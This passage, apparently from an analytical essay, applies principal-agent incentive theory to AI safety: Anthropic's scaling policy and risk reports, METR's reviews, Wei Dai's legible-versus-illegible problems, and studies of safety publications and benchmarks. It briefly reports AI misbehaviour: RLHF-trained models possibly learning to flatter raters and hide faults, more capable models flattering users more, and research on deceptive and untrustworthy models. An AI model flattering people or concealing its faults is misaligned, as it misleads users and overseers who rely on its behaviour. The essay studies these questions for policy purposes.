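The policy's effect on security comes closer to what Holmstrom and Milgrom described. ASL-3 also required Anthropic to protect its model weights from theft. Karnofsky writes that in practice the company concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Model weights are very large files, so these limits give defenders time to notice a theft.

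He thinks the policy made Anthropic build up its security capacity faster, which he welcomes. But he worries that the focus on model weights left too little effort for the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against many kinds of attack. If he is right, this is multi-task distortion within security work.

This could have happened without general security shrinking. Suppose a security team grew from 10 people to 20 while the number guarding the weights rose from 3 to 13. General security would still have 7 people, but at the old proportions it would have had 14. Whether the policy deprived it of those 7 extra people depends on why the team grew. If the company would have hired them anyway, the policy diverted them. If it hired them only because of the policy, general security lost nothing, and critics could say at most that a better policy would have spread the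 new staff more evenly. Karnofsky gives no headcounts, budgets or dates, so his account doesn't show which of these happened.

The account also does not show that the company became less secure. Karnofsky calls the limits on outgoing data a reasonable use of effort and says only that it "isn't obvious" to him that protecting the weights should come first. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably meets even without the limits on outgoing data, the measure that received special attention.

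Many of the neglected improvements were probably checkable. For example, an auditor can confirm that a company updates its software promptly or removes old accounts. Such tasks would have been neglected because they were not in the policy, and adding them could correct this. The episode is therefore evidence that rewarded work can displace unrewarded work at an AI company, but it is much weaker evidence about exploratory risk research, which no one can list in advance.

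Karnofsky comes closer to that kind of work when he discusses who carries out a safety policy. Much of the compliance work falls to the employees who care most about safety, and he warns that it can divert them from what should be their top priorities. The theory predicts that distortion would be worst among these experts, because they are scarce and their time cannot easily expand. But he presents this as a danger of demanding too much for too little benefit, and does not describe a particular investigation that someone dropped.

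### Pressure to stay below a threshold

Karnofsky also describes a security requirement that would have been hard to meet even if no one neglected any task. People at Anthropic generally understood the higher safety levels to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and the leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. A report by RAND, a research organisation, called security against the most capable attackers "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way to meet the requirement in time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

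Declaring that a model had crossed the line would therefore have greatly damaged the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the abilities in question, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result, but he wished the pressure were not there.

In the multi-task model, the agent cannot influence the noise in the measure of his work, but Anthropic both ran the tests and decided what they meant. It could therefore be tempted to read doubtful evidence in its own favour, as could a company with a single safety task and unlimited staff. The English ambulance trusts that "corrected" their response times did something related but cruder, since they changed the records themselves.

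Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its evidence on biological risk. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models become available before such trials end.

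The cost of a safeguard can affect whether a company declares that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, and managers adopt a safeguard only if it costs less than that harm multiplied by the chance that the model is dangerous. They will adopt a safeguard that costs 10 once they think the chance exceeds 10%, but they will wait until it exceeds 80% to adopt one that costs 80. If a policy requires the safeguard as soon as the company declares the threshold crossed, managers who don't want to pay 80 have a reason to withhold the declaration, even if they privately put the chance at 50%.

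Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with this. It was able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, and it activated them in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky felt the pressure over the higher levels, whose safeguards Anthropic could not manage. But the two situations differed in other ways, and his is the only description of the second.

Staff also had less motive to work towards such a distant target. Karnofsky writes that the urgency of the ASL-3 effort disappeared when staff turned to ASL-4. They could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement did not take effect soon. Gibbons's warning about thresholds concerned workers who stop once they have earned the bonus, but workers very far below the threshold also have little reason to make an effort. Karnofsky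 concludes that a goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

### What the safeguards report taught its writers

When Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections, it wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found it helpful because gathering information from many parts of the company in one place showed where the protections were weakest and which parts of the argument mattered most.

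The report continued to influence decisions. When staff considered exempting a customer from the classifiers or changing how the classifiers worked, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky likes this arrangement because it discourages, but does not forbid, changes that add risk.

This testimony suggests that writing documents and investigating can support each other, as theory would predict here because the writers knew the work and expected to return to the subject. An author's opinion that his own report was useful is modest evidence, though Anthropic agrees and made the report the model for its later risk reports. Writing did not reveal everything. If the eleven-month gap was in the protections that Anthropic switched on in May 2025, it must have been open in February 2026, when the company published its first full risk report.

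### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy on February 24, 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The new version moves protection against theft by states into the recommendations and drops the commitment to pause. It keeps the ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap now lists public goals for reducing risk, and the company promises to grade itself on them. One goal is to start unconventional research projects on information security. Another is to find flaws in its own systems more effectively than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Karnofsky says the roadmap's discussion of security also gives a sense of the ordinary work that had lost out. A team that misses a goal faces embarrassment, annoyed leaders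 and poorer performance reviews, but not a halt to training.

In the multi-task model's terms, Anthropic weakened its strongest incentive and extended a milder one to more tasks. Karnofsky admits he cannot be sure the milder incentive will work, but he hopes specific, realistic goals will motivate people better than a threat attached to impossible ones.

The risk reports have no pass mark. Under the old policy, he argues, their writers would always have needed to show either that the models were below a threshold or that the safeguards were sufficient. He expects honesty to be easier without consequences for failing to show this. He accepts that nothing in the policy forces a company to write a good report, and relies on employees who take the subject seriously and on outsiders who compare different companies' reports. Kerr would have objected to relying on employees to do good work that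 the policy does not reward.

According to GovAI, outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic itself considers the public report significantly redacted. Karnofsky defends the late start on the grounds that reviewers would see sensitive information and could damage the company with an unfair verdict that it could not easily answer in public. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find, since many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them. The company began commissioning reviews voluntarily while it gained experience.

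GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the new version at first, mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it, and they prefer Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment openly to the two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind its rivals, or kept it and used the exception, which would have given the company a reason to argue that its own models added little risk. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

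They also suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. Published staffing figures would show outsiders how a company divides its effort, which Karnofsky's account does not, but they would not show how good the work was.

### Whether distortion was the reason

Many critics thought the main issue was the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people had relied on the commitments and that abandoning them will make future agreements harder, between companies and with governments. He quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had told a critic of the first version that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger later said he meant only that the policy stated its limits clearly, not that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic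 employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

Mowshowitz does not think Anthropic should have paused merely because it had said it would, and he gives the company credit for announcing the change before it broke the old rules. His objection to the new goals is about incentives. The penalty for breaking a commitment was that people would be angry, and he reads Karnofsky as treating that anger as another reason to have no commitments. Mowshowitz expects public goals to help, but doubts the fear of missing them will make Anthropic invest enough in precautions.

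A more suspicious reading is that "distortion" is a convenient reason to drop a burdensome promise. Almost any binding rule diverts effort from something, so a company can make this complaint about whichever rule it finds hardest to keep. The reasons Anthropic gave in its announcement lend this reading some support. It cited the difficulty of telling when a model had crossed a threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. It did not mention that the policy had drawn effort away from ordinary security. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

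Distortion also does not easily explain which commitments Anthropic kept. Karnofsky's example of misdirected effort comes from the ASL-3 security standard, which remains in force, while Anthropic dropped the commitment that could have stopped it from training new models. Karnofsky could fairly reply that the higher levels would have required far more work on protecting weights and so made the imbalance much worse.

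Other evidence counts against the suspicious reading. Karnofsky began to push for the change in February 2025, a year before Anthropic made it, and Habryka, a harsh critic, says that Karnofsky had long described the commitments as weaker than his colleagues did. An insider's statement that the company may have underinvested in basic security is also embarrassing for the company. Both explanations could be true, since a promise can harm both safety work and business.

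A second employee, Drake Thomas, agrees with Karnofsky on the main point. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Thomas writes that the original approach "leads to misprioritization and bad outcomes" and distorts both incentives and beliefs. He also says that he felt something like grief for the first version, and that he and other employees showed poor judgment in presenting its commitments as ironclad. This admission makes him more credible, but he gives no example of work that staff neglected. He also worked for the same company and had read drafts of the new policy, so his agreement is not independent confirmation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and neither man's account shows how those frameworks affected effort there.

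### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, soon provided a partial test of Karnofsky's prediction that milder consequences would make reporting more honest. The report concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to support it. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models now did too well on most of the relevant tests for the scores to be informative. It had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which favoured the reassuring conclusion, though a single error like this is not a sign of bias. METR based its own agreement partly on its own tests and on the fact that nobody had publicly reported such automation.

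The policy changed again in the summer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since February. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model crosses the automated research threshold if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up plausibly comes from AI.

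In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

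METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, found that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a separate assessment for October, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, although Brinsa notes that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just written in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

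By then, crossing the automated-research threshold no longer required a pause. As GovAI describes version 3.0, crossing it commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its roadmap, which is a mild consequence. Yet the public report still expressed less doubt than the private one about being below the threshold. Anthropic may still have had other reasons for caution, such as how investors, regulators and rivals would react. The wording could also have been an honest summary of a best estimate that was below 2. One sentence in one report is not enough to determine which explanation is right, but it does show that removing the pause did not by itself make the public version as frank as the private one.

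The new reports also disclose information that Anthropic could have withheld, such as the gap in the classifiers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admits that he was wrong to be sceptical of the reports, because Anthropic was revealing a lot of this information, some of it alarming. The understated figure came to light within three months because Anthropic gave METR the private report and much internal data.

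METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence and have to trust METR's judgment.

The terms of these reviews also vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, and did neither. But reviewers who see only a company's report can judge its reasoning and still not learn what the staff chose not to investigate.

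## Which AI safety problems get researched

Anyone can count the topics on which safety researchers publish, even without access to a company's records. Outsiders might therefore be able to tell whether exploratory risk research is neglected in favor of problems where progress is easy to show. Progress on those problems might also do harm without drawing researchers away from exploratory work.

### Solving the problems that leaders understand

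Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, argued this in November 2025 in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. The argument has four steps:

1. Company leaders and policymakers understand some safety problems. They are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while those problems look unsolved. Dai calls these problems legible.
2. Other problems are illegible, because they are obscure, hard to understand or in a blind spot that many people share. Leaders may well release a system with these problems unsolved.
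3. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so the release comes sooner.
4. Researchers then have less time for the illegible problems.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems, much like work that makes AI more capable, has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe. Researchers and funders probably overlook illegible problems too, so few people work on them.

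Dai's examples of legible problems include an AI that helps terrorists build biological weapons on demand. The essay gives no example of an illegible problem because Dai expected most readers to misunderstand or dismiss it, but a later post lists some. A problem can also be clear to one group and obscure to another. Work on a legible problem can still be hard to check. For example, the risk of model theft is easy to understand, but outsiders can't see most of the work that prevents it.

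Suppose one team at a company needs three more years to solve a clear problem, and another needs six to solve an obscure one. Nobody moves between the teams, but the company can hire more people for the clear problem and solve it in two years.

| Situation | Release | Clear problem at release | Obscure problem at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders wait for the clear problem | Year 3 | Solved | 3 of 6 years' work done |
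| The same, with new staff on the clear problem | Year 2 | Solved | 2 of 6 years' work done |
| Leaders come to understand both problems | Year 6 | Solved | Solved |
| Leaders release in year 2 regardless | Year 2 | Unsolved | 2 of 6 years' work done |
| The same, with new staff on the clear problem | Year 2 | Solved | 2 of 6 years' work done |

In the second row, the obscure problem loses a year of work because a restraint on release was lifted. Its team is as large as before, so effort substitution cannot explain the loss. Hiring more people or protecting a separate research team can prevent effort substitution but would not prevent this harm. The harm also differs from the false confidence that an unread safety case creates, since the leaders may be right that the clear problem is solved.

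### Whether companies wait

Dai's first step drew the most criticism. One commenter called it the "halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that flaws in the document describing how Anthropic's models should behave were very unlikely to make the company slow down. If nobody improved the document, equally dangerous models would arrive just as fast and behave worse. The last two rows of the table show this case, where adding staff to the clear problem does only good.

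Dai replied that the argument could be limited to problems that are likely to delay a release. The narrower argument still holds logically, but it is unclear how many such problems there are. Weapons misuse was plausibly one under Anthropic's old safety policy, since the staff who built classifiers against it also removed a reason to pause. But Anthropic later dropped its commitment to pause, which suggests that leaders will wait only a limited time even for a problem they understand.

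Work on a clear problem can also give leaders more reason to wait. Another commenter noted that researchers strengthen the case for caution when they keep breaking every defence against misuse.

### Whether clear problems lead to obscure ones

Dai attributes a different reply to Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. On this view, some clear problems have to come first, because researchers who learn to align today's models gain knowledge and skills they will need to align systems too capable for people to supervise directly. Dai would ask Christiano whether there are even more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

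John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that the ways people make progress on clear problems often make the obscure ones worse, and RLHF is his main example. This worries him more than the risk that solved problems will make people overconfident. He doesn't explain how RLHF does this in his comment, but one possibility is that a model trained to earn good ratings learns to flatter its raters, which makes it look better behaved and makes its other faults harder to notice.

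Dai prefers making obscure problems clear, and calls this "almost as good as solving" them. Leaders have little reason to adopt a solution to a problem they do not recognise, but once they recognise it they may wait, as in the third row of the table. Dai adds that once a problem is clear, further work on it can become harmful if other problems are still obscure, so researchers should move on.

One commenter drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that the best time to start working on a problem may be once it is clear. It is easiest to solve then, because researchers can build examples of it and test remedies. Whether researchers should move on at that point depends mostly on whether leaders would hold back a release because of the problem.

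A more sceptical reader suggested that many obscure problems may be obscure for a good reason, and that the argument could lead scarce researchers into fruitless work. The argument had some effect on at least one reader, who reported caring slightly less about protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Another reader admitted that nobody can easily tell which people working on obscure problems are achieving something. A funder of exploratory risk research has the same difficulty.

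### What companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorizes 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It also assesses how much each line of research would make the companies' products more useful.

| Topic | Papers | Expected effect on products |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Much more helpful models |
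| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 19 | Indirect, possibly large |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Allows use where errors are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Some lessons for making models more capable |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Could make models less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Much more reliable models |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs | 2 | None soon |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little |
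| Models built to misbehave, for study | 1 | Little |
| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Growing as companies deploy agents |
| Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 0 | Little, beyond allowing wider use |

Commercial value fits the top of the table well, but not the three papers on honesty. Ease of checking fits less well. Interpretability had twice as many papers as safety evaluations, even though regulators can read evaluation scores and most customers would never notice progress in interpretability. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's history and values may explain interpretability's place.

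"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" lists three topics that companies are likely to keep neglecting: models built to misbehave, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design. Companies may avoid the first, it argues, because evidence that models can deceive people might bring new regulation, and a company that knew of a danger could more easily be found negligent. That would discourage a company from looking for dangers even if it had researchers to spare. Safety by design has had outside support, including £59 million from a British government agency for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees.

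A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The companies' safety work increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with risks that arise once models are in use, such as medical errors, misinformation and persuasion. None of the companies' or universities' papers covered addiction to chatbots.

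These risks are not obscure, since some had already led to lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial motives and a preoccupation with existential risk. But the universities' share was only 6%, so company incentives cannot be the whole explanation. University researchers also lack data on how people use the products, because companies rarely share it.

### The growth of safety research at conferences

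In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used AI models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Of the 2,182 safety papers over the six years, 72% concerned interpretability, attacks on models to find their weaknesses, or training models to behave well. Only 28 concerned controlling untrustworthy models, deception, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risk, four topics closer to the catastrophes that motivate the field. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements.

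Silva mainly asked whether safety research considers racial harm. None of the 2,182 papers named Black communities in its abstract, partly because the classification put most work on social bias in a separate category, AI ethics. Still, researchers have measured such harms for years, so a topic can fall outside safety research even when it isn't hard to measure.

The number of AI safety papers depends heavily on what counts as safety. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that AI researchers overlook addiction and the loss of skills, counts over 2,000 safety papers at leading conferences in 2025, up from about 600 in 2022. An earlier study classified 1,882 papers as safety research, but Silva's method put only 27% of them in that category.

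A topic's share of papers can also fall when the number of papers on it doesn't. Agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and goals mathematically, fell from 17.6% of Silva's safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers rose from about six to about eight over that period, but the rest of the field grew much faster.

### Tests for known dangers

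Benchmarks offer a closer look at exploratory work. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and sorted them by the kind of risk they test:

- 170 test familiar risks with prepared questions or attacks;
- 33 look for new forms of a risk that researchers already expect;
- 5 test problems that other fields have documented but safety testers usually ignore;
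- 2 can reveal behaviour that nobody had predicted.

In one rare exception, researchers had language models write many new test questions, which revealed faults nobody had planned to look for. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

We would expect this imbalance if researchers put most of their effort into problems where progress is easy to show. But benchmarks also suit familiar risks because they need fixed questions and a score. Researchers looking for unknown dangers may choose open-ended experiments that never become benchmarks, and Yu and colleagues would not have counted those experiments.

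### Whether safety scores measure safety

A high score on a safety benchmark may not reflect safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined chat models' results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single score for general ability. They calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score. A correlation of 1 means that the benchmark ranks models exactly as general ability does, and 0 means no relation.

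The correlation with general capability was 0.82 for a test of ethical knowledge and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Three tests of social bias had weak correlations, between −0.37 and 0.33. Resistance to flattery had a correlation of −0.67, so more capable models tended to flatter users more. Ren and colleagues called presenting gains in ability as progress on safety "safetywashing".

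If a company gets credit for such a score, it can earn that credit by building the bigger model it already planned to build. This fits George Baker's account of misaligned measures better than it fits effort substitution. When the correlation is high, the score is weak evidence of extra safety work. The benchmark can still be useful, because a model that knows more may mislead people less.

Later studies found no general rule. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' quality and their safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data for nine benchmarks that it treats as not susceptible to safetywashing. Scores on most of the nine were largely unrelated to each other, except for three benchmarks that test resistance to jailbreaks.

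Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and decides which are unsafe. Its usual score, F1, combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often its warnings are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets

2π / (1 + π)

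where π is the share of records that are unsafe. With π at 0.527 the score is 0.69, which beat five of the 21 real models. On the same benchmark, the correlation with a standard knowledge test was 0.71 for a balanced measure of accuracy and only 0.16 for the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless.

The benchmarks also gave conflicting results about which models were safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records, the worst result of the 18. AgentHarm's score does not separate refusing a task from failing at it, so a weak model can look safe. A company that can choose which result to publish could therefore pick a flattering one without doing more safety work.

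### What would show crowding out

Topic counts are consistent with the idea that easily measured problems draw research away from others, but they are equally consistent with other explanations. Some topics are neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on them. Delaney and colleagues note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading supporter of agent foundations, moved away from it after growing pessimistic about getting results in time. Regulators' demand for documents had no obvious part in that decision. Researchers' skills also matter, since someone who has trained language models for years can more easily study them than write mathematical philosophy. Commercial value explains much of the work on human feedback.

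Where researchers do respond to rewards, those rewards may come from conference reviewers, who want results they can check, rather than from AI regulators. Publication counts also miss the work that matters most here, because a careful search that finds no danger seldom becomes a paper, and companies keep some findings secret for security or competitive reasons. A topic could therefore disappear from journals even as more people work on it. Strauss and colleagues found signs that public AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been withholding papers from competitors.

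Better evidence would come from company records of staff time and computing use by project, including unpublished and abandoned work, from before and after a reward for checkable work was introduced. Researchers would also need a comparison group doing similar research without the reward. If both groups abandoned a topic around the same time, the likely cause would be fashion or difficulty. If only the rewarded group abandoned it, and cited the new deadlines when rejecting proposals, that would be good evidence that the reward had crowded the topic out.

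Dai's argument does not depend on anyone changing their work, so those records would not test it. Researchers would need a history of release decisions showing which launches a company delayed, which unsolved problem it was waiting for, and how soon it launched after someone solved that problem.

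## Ways to reduce the distortion

Regulators and companies have to design rewards for documents without knowing how much those rewards reduce other safety work, because no public records show it. The theory suggests several remedies, but each works only under certain conditions, and most reduce some of the benefit of checkable work.

### Weaker rewards for checkable work

The simplest remedy is to reward documents less, so that staff have less reason to neglect investigation. The same reasoning explains why the contractor does best on a fixed wage. A regulator could weaken the reward without abolishing any duty by asking for a short report on a fixed list of topics and giving no credit for anything beyond it.

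This works only if people would investigate without a reward. In the earlier worked example, the number 6 in the agent's cost function represented his own motivation. If we call that number m and keep k at 0.5, the cost is

½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − m(t₁ + t₂)

The benefit is still 4t₁ + 10t₂, and the table shows how it depends on m.

| Motivation, m | Benefit with no reward | Benefit with a reward of 4 for documents |
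|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 18.7 | 24 |
| 3 | 28 | 28 |
| 6 | 56 | 50.7 |

The reward helps when m is below 3, because the agent does so little of either task unprompted that the reward adds more than it displaces. Above 3, the reward does harm. A regulator cannot observe m and usually has to apply one rule to every company. Weak rewards would suit a company whose leaders already worry about unknown dangers, but would let a careless rival do almost nothing. Contracts that offered only a generous fixed wage did very badly in the experiments, which is some reason for caution about weak rewards.

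### Separate teams

If writing documents and running investigations compete for one person's effort, the employer can give the two tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom study this with two identical workers and many small tasks that either could do. How burdensome each worker finds the job depends only on his total effort, and every task can be measured, though some more noisily than others.

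According to Proposition 5 of Holmstrom and Milgrom's "Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses", two workers should never share responsibility for a task. To get any effort on a task, the employer must offer a reward that matches the worker's marginal cost, even if the worker does only a small part of it. The worker's pay then depends on all the noise in that task's measure. If two workers share the task, the employer must compensate both for this risk, at ½rα²σ² each, where r is the worker's risk aversion, α is the reward rate and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the employer instead divides a set of shared tasks between them, each worker can do the same total amount of work, and the employer pays for the risk on each task only once.

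Holmstrom and Milgrom show in Proposition 6 that if the two workers carry different workloads, the one with the lighter load should get all the tasks that are hardest to measure, and the other should get all the easiest. A worker who can move effort freely will abandon any task that pays less per unit of effort than his others, so all his tasks must pay the same rate. If one task is very hard to measure, the employer must therefore either reward it strongly, which exposes the worker to a lot of risk, or weaken the rewards for everything else he does. Grouping tasks by how easy they are to measure avoids this choice. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that even when the workers start out identical, the best arrangement gives the one with the hard-to-measure tasks less strenuous work and weaker incentives.

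Suppose two employees treat documents and investigation as perfect substitutes, and the benefit is (t₁ + 4)·t₂, as in an earlier example. On fixed wages they do 12 units of work between them, best divided into four of documents and eight of investigation, for a benefit of 64. A bonus for documents that applied to both would reduce the benefit to zero. But if one only writes documents, for a bonus of 6 per unit, and the other only investigates, on a fixed wage, they do 12 units of documents and six of investigation. The benefit then rises from 64 to 96, and the joint surplus from 100 to 114.

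An AI company could apply this by paying a compliance team for delivering complete documents on time, while giving an exploratory team fixed salaries, its own computing budget and no reporting duties. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that firms may organise research and development on the same principle, but nobody appears to have tested it on AI safety teams.

Assigning the two tasks to different people reduces the total benefit when the tasks are not perfect substitutes. In the main worked example, with m = 6 and k = 0.5, a person who does some of both tasks tires less quickly than one who does only one. Two people who each do both, without a reward, produce a benefit of 112, while two specialists, one of them with a reward of 4 for documents, produce 100. The loss is far greater if writing makes investigation easier, so that k is −0.5, because two people who do both then produce 336. Holmstrom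 and Milgrom acknowledge that their model excludes complementary tasks and overstates how freely an employer can divide up work. For example, an odd test result usually turns up while someone is running a required test. With separate teams, the compliance team would have to notice the result and pass it on, and the exploratory team would have to write enough about its findings for others to use them.

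Even with separate teams, if outsiders reward only documents, the company's leaders still have a reason to expand the compliance team and let the exploratory team shrink. A published minimum for staff and computing time, like the one GovAI suggested for Anthropic's goals, would make such a cut visible, but a company could still fill the exploratory team with people who do other work.

### Limits on competing work

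If nobody can measure a task well enough to reward it, an employer can still ban activities that take the worker's time away from it. Holmstrom and Milgrom model a worker who divides his time between the firm's task and private activities that benefit only him, such as personal phone calls. They assume that the employer can ban a private activity but cannot easily limit it, since a rule against all personal calls is simpler to enforce than one that caps them at 2% of working hours.

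An hour on the firm's task is worth p to the firm and earns the worker α. He continues a private activity until another hour of it is worth only α to him. His total hours depend on α alone, so every hour of private activity comes out of the firm's task. The firm should therefore allow an activity only if its average value per hour, at the number of hours the worker would choose, exceeds p.

For example, let p be 10, and let t hours of a private activity be worth 16t − t² to the worker. If α is 6, he spends five hours on it. Those hours are worth 55 to him and cost the firm 50, so the firm should allow the activity. If α is 2, he spends seven hours on it, which are worth 63 to him and cost the firm 70, so the firm should ban it.

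Proposition 3 generalises this. The more strongly the firm rewards its own task, the more freedom it should give the worker. Proposition 4 gives the best reward as

α = p / [1 + rσ²/(dt/dα)]

where dt/dα is the extra time on the firm's task for each unit of reward. A noisier measure lowers the best reward, and a lower reward calls for more bans. On this account, the rigid rules of a bureaucracy are a sensible response to work that nobody can measure well. The banned activities need not be worthless. A firm may do best to ban the more valuable of two activities because workers would spend too long on it.

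The evidence for these propositions is thin. Holmstrom and Milgrom rely partly on casual observation. They also offer another explanation for why some electronics firms used their own sales staff, which is that an employer may find it easier to limit its own employees' outside work, such as selling rivals' products.

At an AI company, the most tempting alternative to safety work is building more capable models. Two proposals would limit that work directly. Three members of the US Congress released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft in December 2026. It would allow CAISI, the federal centre for testing AI, to limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also includes speed limits among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He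 wants the limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop their successors.

These limits are meant to give people time to manage the risks, but they would also reduce what a company gives up when a researcher spends a month on an odd result. That might not lead to more investigation. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat everything the worker does for the firm as one task, but at an AI company, the freed time might go to whichever safety work earns credit, or to products that the limits do not cover. A company could apply the same idea on a smaller scale by forbidding managers to borrow exploratory staff for product launches. A complete ban would be easier to enforce than a cap of, say, a tenth of the staff's time.

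### Judgment by people who see the work

Colleagues often know that an investigation was thorough even if they could not prove it to an auditor. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994), George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy studied bonuses based on this kind of knowledge. The employer and the worker can both see how good the work was, but no court could confirm it, so the employer's only reason to pay the promised bonus is to keep the trust of its staff.

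Breaking the promise saves the bonus, b, once. Keeping it preserves a gain of G in every later period, compared with what the employer would earn after losing that trust. If the interest rate per period is i, workers can rely on the promise only when

b ≤ G / i

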